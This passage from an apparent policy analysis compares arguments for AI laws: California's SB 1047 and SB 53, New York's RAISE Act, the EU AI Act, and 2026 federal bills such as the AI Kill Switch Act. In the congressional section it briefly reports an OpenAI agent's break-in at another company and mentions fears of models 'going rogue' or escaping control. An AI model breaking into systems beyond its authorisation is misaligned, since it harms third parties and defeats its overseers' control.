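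In the survey of 129 state legislators, 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans chose formal government regulation of AI. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight, and they ranked private companies much higher as a source of advice than Democrats did. Both parties were about equally willing to listen to academics on AI's ethical and social effects.

Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a notification law as a first step, while Republicans may accept it hoping to avoid anything stronger. SB 53 relies on the same kind of mild rule, so support for it is weak evidence that legislators would support liability or licensing.

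The study also suggests that warnings about catastrophe have an advantage. Bipartisan action was more likely when supporters said AI created a new problem than when they said it worsened one the parties already fought over, such as racial injustice. Neither party is identified with the issue of AI escaping human control, though remedies such as a new regulator raise old arguments about the size of government. The study covers only bills that passed between 2019 and 2022, none of them about frontier models, so applying its finding to warnings about catastrophe is an extrapolation.

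### "Trustworthy AI" in Europe

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, arguing that people and companies would use AI more if they could trust it. "Trust is a must, not a nice to have," said Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge of digital policy. The Commission also promised that one European law would spare companies a patchwork of national ones. In the United States, opponents of state AI laws make the same complaint about a patchwork when they argue for overriding those laws.

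The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems used in areas such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, the EU "scrambled" to deal with generative AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* puts it, and legislators added duties for general-purpose models. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, face extra duties because of their "systemic risk".

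The Act became law in August 2024, but companies soon used its hopeful argument against it. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause to protect Europe's competitiveness. That November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply in August 2026, saying that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and member governments agreed to delay the rules until December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

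The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025. The rules for general-purpose models, which responded most directly to alarm about powerful models, have kept to their timetable better than the high-risk rules, which were based on everyday trust. This may have little to do with the arguments, because the general-purpose rules affect a few large developers, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of ordinary businesses.

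### Proposals in Congress

None of the main federal proposals of 2026 has become law as of December:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed it in July. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that this was days after OpenAI disclosed its agent's break-in at another company. Lieu called the bill urgent and pointed to the danger of a model that had "gone rogue".
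- The FRONTIER Act would require risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, combined a warning with two promises. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), he says that it will protect Americans from catastrophic risk, give developers "clear rules of the road" and keep the United States ahead in AI. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who developed it with him, has since revised it.
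- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff's office presented it as a safety package to put guardrails on frontier development.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats and one Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

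Arguments for a bill matter less when congressional leaders don't schedule a vote on it. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September, during the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation, that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy was preparing his own kill switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and the Republican Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

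### The push to override state laws

A federal law can override, or "preempt", state laws on the same subject. People who want Congress to do this for AI argue that fifty sets of rules would burden companies and, in the race narrative, help China. In June 2025 senators tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how they made compliance a condition of receiving broadband money. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

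Later proposals offered federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws. One was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft was at least as strict as those laws in one respect, since companies would have had to report some incidents that had not yet caused any harm (FPF, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

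Safety advocates mostly accepted the draft's description of the danger but objected to how much it would preempt. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would do more harm than good.

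The sponsors made concessions on overriding state laws. Policy Gradients reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws only on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, and would have mostly left states free to regulate how people use AI. By December, none of the three strongest bills overrode stricter state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

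Bullock dates the wider change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Incidents probably made it harder to argue for removing protections. The state laws may also have helped, because a federal bill now had to offer more than California and New York already did. If so, SB 53 has influenced federal policy despite its modest requirements.

### Why the argument can't be separated from the law

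The table leaves out Illinois's SB 315, which follows the same model as the laws in California and New York.

| Law | Leading argument | Danger named | Benefit promised | Outcome | Signs of durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developers must prevent disasters | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks | Scientific advances, public computing | Vetoed in 2024 | None, though SB 53 kept some of its ideas |
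| SB 53 | Transparency builds trust | Biological attacks, hacking, loss of control | A safe industry that keeps leading | In force since January 2026 | Other states followed; Newsom leaves office in January 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Large developers should follow published safety plans | Much the same as SB 53 | A common standard with California | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not yet tested |
| EU AI Act | Trust makes people use AI | Harm to health, safety and rights | Wider use, one European market | Law since 2024, applied in stages | High-risk rules postponed |
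| Federal bills of 2026 | Prevent catastrophe with clear national rules | Loss of control, catastrophic risk | Continued American leadership | None passed | Will lapse in January 2027 |

SB 53 and the EU AI Act promised trust and became law, but this is weak evidence that hopeful arguments work better. At least six things changed between the two California bills: the argument, the requirements, industry support, the expert advice, federal policy and the abilities of the models. Comparing the bills therefore can't isolate the effect of the argument. The other laws don't solve this problem, because New York and Illinois borrowed from California and the EU has a different political system.

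The arguments a politician can make for a bill also depend on what the bill does. Wiener could more credibly say that safety doesn't stifle success when his bill asked companies to publish their plans than when it could have blocked a product. A hopeful argument for SB 1047 might have sounded false, and opponents would have pointed to its penalties. Politicians may choose hopeful language because a bill is mild, and the mildness would then explain both the language and the outcome.

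Legislators could test this with little effort. A bill's sponsor could send colleagues one of two letters at random, one stressing catastrophe and the other trust, and compare how many became co-sponsors. Schiff and Schiff used a similar method when they emailed state legislators, but they measured only attention. Co-sponsorship is much closer to what advocates need because it puts a legislator's name on a particular text.
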